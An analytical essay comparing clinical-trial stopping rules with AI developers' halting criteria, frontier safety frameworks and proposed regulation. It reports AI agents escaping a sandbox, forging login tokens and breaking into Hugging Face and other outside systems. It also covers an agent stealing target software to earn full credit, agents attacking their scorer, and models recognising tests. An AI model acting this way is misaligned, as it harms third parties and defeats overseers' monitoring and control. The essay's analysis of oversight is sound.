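OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity inside its research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI learned from this that its agents were the attackers.

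OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the board's significance in early July. The company concedes that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

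An event can be discovered late because nobody saw it, as with the liver damage in the fialuridine patients, or because someone saw it without recognising that it should count as a dose-limiting toxicity. Better monitoring helps with the first problem. For the second, the people who get the alert need a written description of what to look for.

The table compares these delays with those in incidents from earlier sections. All dates are in 2026.

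| Event | When it happened | When the developer or tester discovered it | When it became public | Delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take control of Artifactory | 26 June | 5 July | August | 9 days |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | 9 days from the start |
| Agents in AISI's exercise act against outsiders | From 25 July | 28 July | August | 3 days |
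| Earliest of Anthropic's four break-ins | January | After the July disclosure of the other three | After July | At least 6 months |

The delay for Artifactory ends on the day OpenAI found the administrator accounts, although the alert of 27 June had already revealed part of the activity. Four incidents are far too few to estimate a typical delay, and they exclude any that nobody has found yet. Even so, the nine-day delay was three times as long as the attack on Hugging Face.

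### Would better monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its frontier models. The new system looks for patterns in a model's internal activity, and other models then review that model's reasoning and actions. Business Today reports that when OpenAI ran the records of the July incident through the new system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

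Thirty hours would have been plenty of time to switch off a test. But OpenAI built the system after studying this attack, so the replay is weak evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar one. The replay also doesn't show how many false alarms the system produces, and staff who get too many will start to dismiss them. Better evidence comes from an incident in September, when the system flagged a different escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

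An early alert also has to lead to something. The one on 27 June came two weeks before the attack, and the run continued.

### The arithmetic of missed events

Missed events make a system look safer than it is. Suppose that each event has a chance d of being noticed in time. If the true rate is p, the investigators observe a rate of pd, and the 3+3 formula becomes

chance of escalating = (1 − pd)³ + 3pd(1 − pd)⁵.

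Missing half of all DLTs has the same effect as wrongly attributing half of them to the illness. Either error makes a true rate of 40% look like 20%, which raises the chance of escalating from 31% to 71%.

| True rate | All events seen | Three-quarters seen | Half seen | A quarter seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 81% | 91% | 97% |
| 40% | 31% | 49% | 71% | 91% |
| 60% | 8% | 23% | 49% | 81% |

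The errors build up over successive steps. Suppose a trial has reached a dose with a true toxicity rate of 40%, and the next dose has a rate of 60%. The chance that the trial passes both doses is about 2.5% if doctors see every event, and 35% if they see half of them.

For AI developers, who can do many more runs, missed events mostly raise the number of clean runs they need. Ruling out an attack rate of 1% takes about 300 clean runs if the monitor catches everything, 600 if it catches half and 3,000 if it catches a tenth. A developer can estimate d, the fraction of events detected, by planting known violations in its logs and counting how many its monitors find. OpenAI is adding automated probes that test its detection in a similar way. Dividing the observed rate by d roughly corrects for missed events, but only for the kinds of event that someone thought to plant, and an observed rate of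 zero stays at zero. With a 28-day window, d was zero for fialuridine's liver damage, so the trial would have escalated the dose whatever the true rate.

### Models that recognise a test

AI developers can also miss events because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. This problem has no counterpart in drug trials. If a model behaves badly at a rate p in tests it doesn't recognise, but recognises a share a of its tests and behaves well in those, its measured rate of bad behaviour is p(1 − a).

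More runs don't solve this, because the same clues may be present in all of them. A more dangerous model can even look safer than its predecessor. Suppose one model would misbehave 10% of the time and never recognises a test, while its successor would misbehave 20% of the time but recognises 70% of its tests and behaves well in those. The measured rates would be 10% for the first and 6% for the second.

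Models could already tell tests from real use fairly well in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work, and agent tests matter most here. The study measured only whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they would act on it.

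The evidence from 2026 is about behaviour, and it is mixed. GPT-6 Astra attacked in AISI's exercises even when it recognised the simulation, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 likewise took harmful actions in Anthropic's. The measured rate of harmful actions would be too high if a model saw no reason to hold back because it thought nothing was real, and too low if it behaved well because it thought someone was watching.

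In Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 wrongly believed it was in a test and took real systems for simulated ones. This mistake was dangerous for the organisations it broke into. The agents that attacked Hugging Face correctly believed they were in an evaluation, and they responded by targeting the scorer.

A developer can't correct for evaluation awareness with a single factor, as it might for a monitor that misses half of all events. It has to find out whether recognising a test makes the model behave better or worse, for example by comparing runs with and without clues that it is a test. The developer can also check records of real use, where a model that assumes it is being tested is wrong.

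### When the model is already in use

A developer may discover the event after customers have started using the model, or after the model has helped build its successor. Trial investigators can respond to a late finding by lowering the recommended dose for the next patients, but an AI developer has to decide which systems the finding applies to.

The simplest rule is to redo the original decision with the late event included. If the developer would still have gone ahead, it records the event and continues. If it would have stopped, it takes no further step until it has dealt with the problem. An event should count the same no matter when someone finds it. If late events didn't count, developers with slow monitoring would have an advantage. A heavier penalty for late events would discourage developers from searching their old records, which is how Anthropic found its January case.

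A developer that redoes the decision may be able to keep the product on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in July, and versions of it with reduced safeguards took part in the attack. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product could cut the model's tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. If independent tests confirm this, it would be a good reason to keep selling the product while restricting the model's use in research. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer doesn't have this option, because it can't recall the copies or make people keep the safeguards on, so a late finding can only inform the next release.

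Successor models are harder to deal with, because a model can pass on a problem in several ways. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour. One agent was asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing it. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received full credit. Attempts to probe off-limits systems also became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Unlike a patient's liver damage, which does not spread to the next cohort, a habit that training has strengthened is part of the model's weights, and any model built from those weights starts with it.

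On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and using the research model and the models derived from it. Four days later, it found and shut down one more version from the same family. Without a record of which models descend from which, a developer can't be sure it has stopped them all.

The problem can also spread between models that don't share weights. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found code for forging login tokens that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used it to regain administrator access. The second model may have been no more inclined to attack than any other, but its agents could use the code, which halting the first model would not have removed.

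These routes call for different responses. The developer should also stop any model that shares weights with the one that caused the event, until tests show that the problem is gone. If a successor only learned from the older model's outputs, the developer should test it for the same behaviour before the next step, since it may have picked it up. If the older model only wrote some of the code or ran some of the experiments, the developer should check that work. Stopping every system that an AI model has helped with would soon halt all development, because developers now use their models throughout their research.

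A successor may also lack the fault. Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in AISI's simulated runs, unlike Mythos 5. If that result reflects how Mythos 5.1 behaves outside tests, holding it back because of its predecessor's record would be odd. But a late finding is evidence that the earlier tests missed something, so a successor that the developer cleared with the same tests needs new ones.

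## Who writes the halting criteria in advance?

New tests help only if someone has decided beforehand which results would stop the next step. In a drug trial, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) drafts the protocol, including the definition of a dose-limiting toxicity, usually with the investigators. A regulator and an ethics committee review the draft before anyone takes the drug.

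The US regulator, the FDA, has 30 days to review a proposed first trial and can block it from starting. An ethics committee must also approve the trial. These reviewers rarely write the definition of a dose-limiting toxicity, but a sponsor that expects them to refuse the trial has a reason to write a stricter one.

### What a regulator expects to see

The European Medicines Agency published its current guideline on first-in-human trials in 2017, after a French trial in which one healthy volunteer died and others fell seriously ill. The agency expects separate stopping rules for the individual participant, the cohort, the next increase in dose and the trial as a whole. It also expects sponsors to state whether each stop is final or lasts only until someone has reviewed the data.

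For healthy volunteers, the agency names minimum criteria for stopping. Dosing should stop if one person has a serious adverse reaction at least possibly related to the drug. It should also stop if two people in the same cohort have severe reactions, even in different organs.

This is much stricter than the rules for cancer patients. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in 10% of people and six volunteers take it. The chance that none of them has one is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so the trial would stop almost half the time. At the same rate of DLTs, a 3+3 design would escalate 91% of the time.

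The difference reflects what the participants stand to gain. Healthy volunteers get no medical benefit, so investigators have little excuse for continuing after one of them is hospitalised. Third parties whose software an AI agent attacks also have nothing to gain, so for serious unauthorised actions the one-event rule is a better starting point than the one-third limit from cancer trials.

### Adding events and removing them

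Even a detailed definition can leave room for judgement. *Phase 1 trial of olaratumab monotherapy and in combination with chemotherapy* (Mascarenhas, Ogawa and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of an antibody in 68 children with cancer. Its definition of dose-limiting toxicity covers toxicities of grade 3 or higher outside the blood, with exceptions such as rises in certain liver enzymes lasting fewer than eight days. It also covers "any other significant toxicity" that the primary investigator and the sponsor consider dose-limiting.

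That last clause lets the investigator and sponsor count an event that nobody thought to list, but not excuse one that the definition includes. They apparently never needed it, because the trial's four DLTs, three involving liver enzymes and one a lung infection, were all of a kind that the written rule already covered. The clause is still useful in a first trial of a drug, and it would be more useful for AI, where developers are worse at listing the possible harms.

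Removing an event from a definition usually takes a formal amendment. In the United States, sponsors need the ethics committee's approval before they change a protocol, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to participants. They can therefore tighten a rule at once to remove such a hazard, but need approval before they loosen it.

The vemurafenib trial in children with brain tumours shows how much loosening a rule can change. The investigators began at 550 mg per square metre of body surface, twice a day. Two of the first three children developed a grade 3 rash, which counted as a DLT, so the investigators lowered the dose to 420 mg. At that dose, two of the next three children also had a DLT. Under the original definition, the next dose would have been 330 mg.

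Instead, the investigators made the amendment that exempted short-lived rashes. They treated more children at 420 mg, returned to 550 mg, and recommended that dose, which is two-thirds higher than 330 mg. The change may have helped the patients. *Phase I study of vemurafenib in children* reports in its results table that tumours disappeared or shrank by more than half in five of the nine children enrolled at 550 mg, compared with one of the ten at 420 mg. The groups were tiny and not randomised, so the difference could be due to chance.

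Several things made the amendment accountable. The investigators published both definitions and their reasons. Besides the manufacturer's experience, they had evidence from their own patients, whose rashes cleared up when they stopped the drug and did not return when they restarted it. The investigators also kept the four original DLTs in their table instead of removing them under the new rule. The ethics board of every participating hospital had reviewed the study.

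The arrangement was not perfect. Some of the evidence for relaxing the rule came from the company that makes the drug. The investigators also report no rash as a DLT after the amendment, which is partly true by definition, since they had just exempted most rashes. The paper lists ten grade 3 rashes in total. But a reader can work all of this out from the published report and decide whether the investigators were right.

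### What the AI companies have written

A frontier AI company drafts, approves and can amend its own halting criteria, usually without needing anyone else's permission.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical during development, the company must also have safeguards that minimise the risks of the development itself, whether or not it plans a release. If it has not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, the framework calls for a halt to further development. This is close to a halting criterion, although the trigger is a capability rather than a harmful event.

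At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The equivalent in a drug trial would be letting the sponsor's executives overrule the safety committee, with only the sponsor's board to check them.

Under an exception OpenAI added in 2025 and explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) summarizes the exception more critically, as saying that if someone else cuts corners, OpenAI might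 have to as well. Her summary leaves out the conditions, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

The exception works in the opposite way to the open clause in the olaratumab trial, because the sponsor can use it to relax the rule. No ethics committee would approve a protocol that allowed more toxicity whenever a competing company ran a more dangerous trial. OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, though. Stopping a trial makes its patients safer whatever other companies do, whereas the public may gain little if a careful AI developer stops and a careless one releases a similar model.

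Anthropic relied on the same reasoning when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from 2023, the company promised to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. Under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, it no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy relies more on public risk reports and published plans for improving safeguards.

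The weakness of this position is that a company most needs a rule when it faces close competition. A developer with a comfortable lead can be careful without one. When its rivals are close behind, its executives will be under pressure to find reasons to continue, and the new policy gives them one because it counts close rivals as a reason.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He may well mean it, but no outsider could use that statement to check a decision, because it doesn't specify what evidence would lead the company to that belief.

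In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind the policy. Amodei hopes Anthropic's good practices will spread to other companies through what he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz accepts that this sometimes happens, but he thinks Anthropic also speeds up the race to build more powerful AI, and that even its best practices are inadequate. If he is right, a halting criterion that every company copied from Anthropic would still be too weak.

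The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough to release. A governance body within the company decides whether the argument is good enough. Releases therefore depend on a positive argument for safety and not only on the absence of bad events, but the company again writes the standard and judges whether it has met it.

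### How good are these documents?

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which assesses twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them.

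The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve documents would have scored 52%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting one another's practices. Nearly all companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate or to specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development. In a clinical trial, the risk tolerance corresponds to the limit on the DLT rate, and the capability thresholds correspond to the definition of a DLT.

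The scores measure written policies, and a company may act more or less cautiously than its policy suggests. They also depend on which criteria the assessors chose and how they weighted them, and they predate the 2026 revisions. The absence of pause thresholds is harder to dismiss, because anyone can check for it without a scoring system.

Karnofsky (2024) had already defended vague early policies in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argues that rigorous risk management for AI could take decades to develop, which is too slow. He says companies should instead publish rough commitments, try them, and revise them as problems appear, as they do with their products. He wants critics to pay less attention to a lack of rigour and more to how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the open questions it has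 listed.

This is sensible advice for a new field, and cancer investigators also revise definitions that don't work. But the children's brain tumour trial had a record of what each version would have required. The frequency of revision doesn't show whether the rules are getting stricter or looser, so a company that drops a demanding commitment every year would do well on Karnofsky's first measure. It would be better to check which past decisions would have come out differently under the new version.

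### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports the company's explanation that most of the document dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI made the decision because it had found that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and because its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

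The second event revealed a problem that new thresholds alone wouldn't fix. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. When safeguards depend on an estimate of capability, a model that exceeds the estimate gets too few of them. OpenAI now requires the extended monitoring when training models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which takes about 20% more computing. That is a big improvement, though someone still has to judge whether a new model is as capable as Sol.

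The rewritten framework does not seem to have appeared by early December, but OpenAI has published parts of what it might contain. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because AI systems are harder to argue about rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI says it is still working on a framework to codify these practices.

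In a further post on 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes a safety-case process that requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and acknowledges that this will slow its releases. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI can therefore stop much faster than it could in July, but it still needs a published rule for when to give the order.

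The delay is partly justified, since a hasty rewrite could be worse than the old document. In the meantime, OpenAI has been making decisions under a framework that it considers out of date. A trial sponsor in that position would normally have to follow the old protocol, or stop enrolling patients, until its reviewers approved the new one.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States require companies to have a criterion but mostly let them choose it. Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached. They must explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must not go ahead with development or release if it isn't. The company still proposes where the unacceptable level begins, but the code comes closer than the American laws to requiring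 a halting criterion, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they test for them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

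The Californian rule on changes requires two of the things that made the vemurafenib amendment accountable, a public record and a reason, but it does not require anyone outside the company to agree beforehand. A developer could weaken a threshold, release a model that the old threshold would have blocked, and publish its reasons a few weeks later. Critics would then learn what had happened only after the model was in use.

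OpenAI responded to these laws with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's own basis for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. There are fair reasons for this, since laws rely on fixed quantities such as the amount of computing used in training, which may be poor guides to danger. But it makes a halt harder to check, because an outsider has to know which document the company was following.

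An authority can also act after an event, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A successful lawsuit could make every developer more careful, but it can't replace a DLT definition, because a court would decide years later whether the company should have stopped.

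### An agency that sets the thresholds

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that the US Congress go much further, outlining five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and a general mechanism for "pacing the frontier". He wants a law because voluntary steps bind only the companies that take them. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him calling legislation "the only way to ensure widespread compliance".

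Under the last principle, a public agency would set capability thresholds and corresponding safety requirements. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises the plan in detail, explains that the agency could block a company from training or deploying a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power and suggests that the AI body at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could take on the role.

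Amodei's agency would have more control over the halting criteria than the FDA has in an early cancer trial. The FDA reviews a definition that the sponsor has written for one drug, while the agency would write the thresholds itself and apply them to every company. At least in the US, competing developers would then face the same thresholds, which would remove the main argument for the exceptions in their own policies. But a badly chosen threshold would affect every company.

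The speed limit is more like a DLT observation window than a DLT. Amodei would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before they use a significantly more capable model to develop future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which is within Anthropic's 14-day wait. But Anthropic took at least six months to find the earliest of its own four break-ins, so even a 90-day wait would have been too short. The length of the wait also matters less than whether anyone searches the records during it. Without a search, the wait would delay development without making it much safer.

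### Common limits based on prediction

OpenAI's proposal starts with a numerical limit rather than an agency. In November, Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits" for their models and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki gives a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, as an example of a milestone for that progress.

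The number would come mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Software divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. The pretraining loss measures how badly it does:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here each p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, and n is the number of tokens. Better predictions give a lower loss. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be. He also expects the models to recognise tests more often and become harder to audit.

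In clinical terms, this is a dose ceiling that investigators can raise once they have a better way to monitor patients. It does not require anyone to predict which harm will come first. It also makes effective monitoring a condition for continuing, as any halting plan should.

Davidmanheim objects that loss per token isn't comparable between companies, because Anthropic's software divides the same text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If the first model's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second's divides it into 1,300, their losses per token are 900/1,000, or 0.90, and 900/1,300, or 0.69. The second model would appear to have reached Pachocki's danger zone although it is no better than the first. Developers could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead and using the same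 test passages.

OpenAI broadened the idea on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. Its leaders called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, with the limits rising as safety measures and human abilities improved. Before crossing each threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards, and the first test would be whether they could monitor the system. The company wants the same rules for all developers so that careful ones don't lose business to careless ones.

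### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's loss curve, though companies rarely share theirs. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

First, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of a model's ability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures he uses for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests.

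| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Blocked by a limit at 0.88? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes |

The limit of 0.88 is only an illustration. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scores 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

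Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. His third is that if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), his evidence is that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

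The figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 are a serious problem for any limit based on loss alone. They don't refute Pachocki's whole plan, because he proposed "other measurements" too. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since a limit on loss per token would make its models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. That interest doesn't affect the comparison in the table, because all four models came from OpenAI.

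Kaplan would add measures of a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies and a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one. The ability to evade monitoring seems the most useful of these measures for a halting criterion, because a model that can hide its actions from its monitors makes every other safety result less reliable, while a high score on a general test may be good news.

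### Would the incumbents write the rules?

Many objections to these plans concern the people behind them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei says much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects that companies with "armies of lawyers" would write the rules aimed at them and shut out newcomers. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* connects this worry to the economist George Stigler's argument in the 1970s that industries usually acquire the regulation they are subject to.

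Hot Air goes further, alleging that the outside experts who would audit AI companies mostly come from a movement with close ties to Anthropic. Much of the piece is insinuation, but finding independent experts is a real difficulty. Few people outside the companies know enough about frontier training to set a threshold for halting it, and many of those people have worked with the companies or taken their money.

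Drug trials suggest that companies can be allowed to draft the criteria, since sponsors routinely do so. Patients are protected because reviewers can reject what sponsors propose, employ their own experts and keep their jobs if the drug fails. An AI agency would need the same independence. It would also need access inside companies because, as The New Indian Express points out, a satellite can count missiles, but nobody can tell from outside whether a data centre is training its own successor or answering routine questions.

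Companies have already tried drafting legislation. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discussed a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much state law. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. In his November essay, Amodei said that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, a position Mowshowitz strongly supports. Public criticism may have had some influence on Amodei's position, although the order of events alone doesn't prove it.

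Other critics think Amodei's plan would restrain the companies too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". Congress would then decide the matter itself instead of leaving it to an agency or a company. But someone would still have to define that phrase precisely enough for a developer to know which training run to stop.

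A dispute about computing power shows why it is hard to write the criteria without the companies. Sample legislation that Anthropic circulated would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A critic quoted by Hot Air calls this a way to burden smaller firms, because frontier models use about 10²⁷ and California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. But Kaplan has disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. If his figure covers every stage of training, those models fall below the state thresholds, and the lower threshold that looked self-serving would cover more of Anthropic's own models. Before he published the figure, legislators choosing between the two thresholds had to guess how many of Anthropic's models each would cover.

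## Who decides when the evidence is ambiguous?

Some events will fit a halting criterion badly, however carefully it is worded. Someone then has to decide whether the event counts, often before anyone knows what caused it. In drug trials, this decision can fall to several people, who see different evidence and face different consequences if they are wrong.

### Judges in a drug trial

The investigator usually judges first. In an Australian melanoma trial, *Pilot early phase II study of decitabine and carboplatin*, the investigator assesses whether the treatment caused a serious adverse event, and the sponsor decides whether to end the trial. The investigator knows the patient, while the sponsor can compare patients across hospitals. Both may have hoped for years that the drug would work, and a commercial sponsor also loses money if it doesn't.

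Many trials have an independent committee. *Reversal of the neurological deficit in acute stroke* describes a trial of a breathing device in which investigators must report every serious event within 24 hours to two clinicians and a statistician who do not help run the study.

Such committees can often see evidence that the doctors can't. Doctors in many trials are "blinded", meaning they don't know who receives the drug and who receives a placebo, so that this doesn't influence how they judge symptoms. But they also can't notice if everyone who fell ill was taking the drug. In a heart disease trial, *Low-dose interleukin 2 for the reduction of vascular inflammation*, the investigators must halt the trial after three serious or severe reactions among the first ten patients. An independent committee then reviews the unblinded data, and the trial can resume only after regulators approve a change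 to the protocol.

*Safety and Immunogenicity Study of Multiclade HIV-1 Adenoviral Vector Vaccine* describes an African HIV vaccine trial that treated clear and unclear events differently. The stopping rules applied as soon as a clinician judged that the vaccine had probably or definitely caused a grade 4 event. If the vaccine had only possibly caused it, or if the event was grade 3 and at least possibly related, the independent board, whose members had the least stake in the vaccine, heard about it immediately and discussed a pause. For a grade 4 event, the clinician's choice between "possibly" and "probably" therefore determined whether the board or the stopping rules decided what happened next.

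Small trials may have no independent board. In *Rapid intravenous symptom-inhibiting fentanyl induction (SIFI)*, a pilot study, the investigators themselves watch for events that would put the trial on hold, such as two possibly related serious events in participants' first week. No outsider decides on the halt, but the ethics board must approve a restart.

### The cilengitide trial

A committee can also make it harder for an event to count as a DLT. *Phase I/II trial of cilengitide with cetuximab, cisplatin and 5-fluorouracil* (Vermorken, Guigay and colleagues, 2011) tested three doses of cilengitide with three established drugs in ten patients with head and neck cancer. A treatment-related toxicity of grade 3 or 4 counted as a DLT if the Safety Monitoring Committee confirmed that it was "relevant", a word the definition did not explain. Treatment-related deaths and any grade 4 toxicity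 not on a list of exclusions always counted, so the committee's discretion mostly concerned grade 3.

The exclusions covered severe rash, nausea and vomiting, because doctors expect these from the established drugs. They also covered fatigue, even if the investigator attributed it to cilengitide.

Vermorken and colleagues report no DLTs, although all ten patients had a grade 3 or 4 event at some point. The investigators attributed such events to cilengitide in three patients, always after the three-week window. The absence of DLTs therefore results from the window and the exclusions, and there is no sign that the committee dismissed any events.

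One of those late events shows how an investigator can lean towards caution. Ten months after starting treatment, and two weeks after the last dose, a patient's throat swelled up. The patient had started taking bisoprolol, a heart drug known to cause such swelling, the day before, and the swelling went away the day the patient stopped taking it. The investigator still recorded the event as related to cilengitide. The form's only options were "related" and "not related", so the investigator could not record any doubt.

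A committee that must confirm each toxicity can correct an overcautious investigator, but not one who fails to report a problem. The committee can only lower the count, which makes escalation more likely. An AI company creates the same bias if staff need a manager's agreement to raise an alarm.

### The morning of 11 January 2016

The French trial that led European regulators to revise their guideline shows what can happen when nobody is responsible for deciding. Biotrial, a research company in Rennes, was testing the drug BIA 10-2474 on healthy volunteers for the Portuguese company Bial. Two government inspectors, d'Autume and Duhamel, reconstructed the events hour by hour in *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (2016).

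| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday evening | Biotrial sends a volunteer who has taken five daily doses of 50 mg to hospital; its letter mentions a possible link to the drug |
| 20:40 | The on-call investigator tells the doctor who will give Monday's doses |
| Overnight | Biotrial's duty doctor refuses to take the volunteer back, because the company could not monitor him properly |
| Monday, 07:30 | The hospital calls back its neurology resident |
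| From 08:00 | Biotrial gives the other volunteers their sixth dose |
| About 09:00 | A Biotrial doctor phones the hospital for news |
| 09:56 | The volunteer's score on a 15-point scale of consciousness is 8, down from 14 at 05:12 |
| Afternoon | Bial and Biotrial suspend dosing |

The volunteer died on 17 January. Experts later concluded that the drug had clearly caused the injuries of five of the six volunteers in his group who went to hospital, but they could not establish how, according to *examen des données cliniques et d’imagerie cérébrale des volontaires sains*, a paper by the French drug regulator, ANSM.

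Staff told the inspectors that they had expected the man to come back and that the hospital hadn't called. One explanation was that nobody had considered whether to continue.

The protocol would not have prompted Biotrial's doctors to ask that morning. It called for suspending dose increases if at least half of the group had severe events, meaning events that kept a volunteer from carrying out daily activities. It set no threshold for events that were life-threatening or put someone in hospital, and it had no rule for stopping doses within a group. A consensus paper on such trials, *Who is a ‘healthy subject’?*, says that every protocol needs such a rule.

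D'Autume and Duhamel found that the protocol broke no regulation and that Biotrial had followed it. They still held the company responsible for three major failings. It gave the other volunteers the sixth dose without asking how the hospitalised man was, it didn't tell them about him or ask whether they still consented, and it informed the authorities too late.

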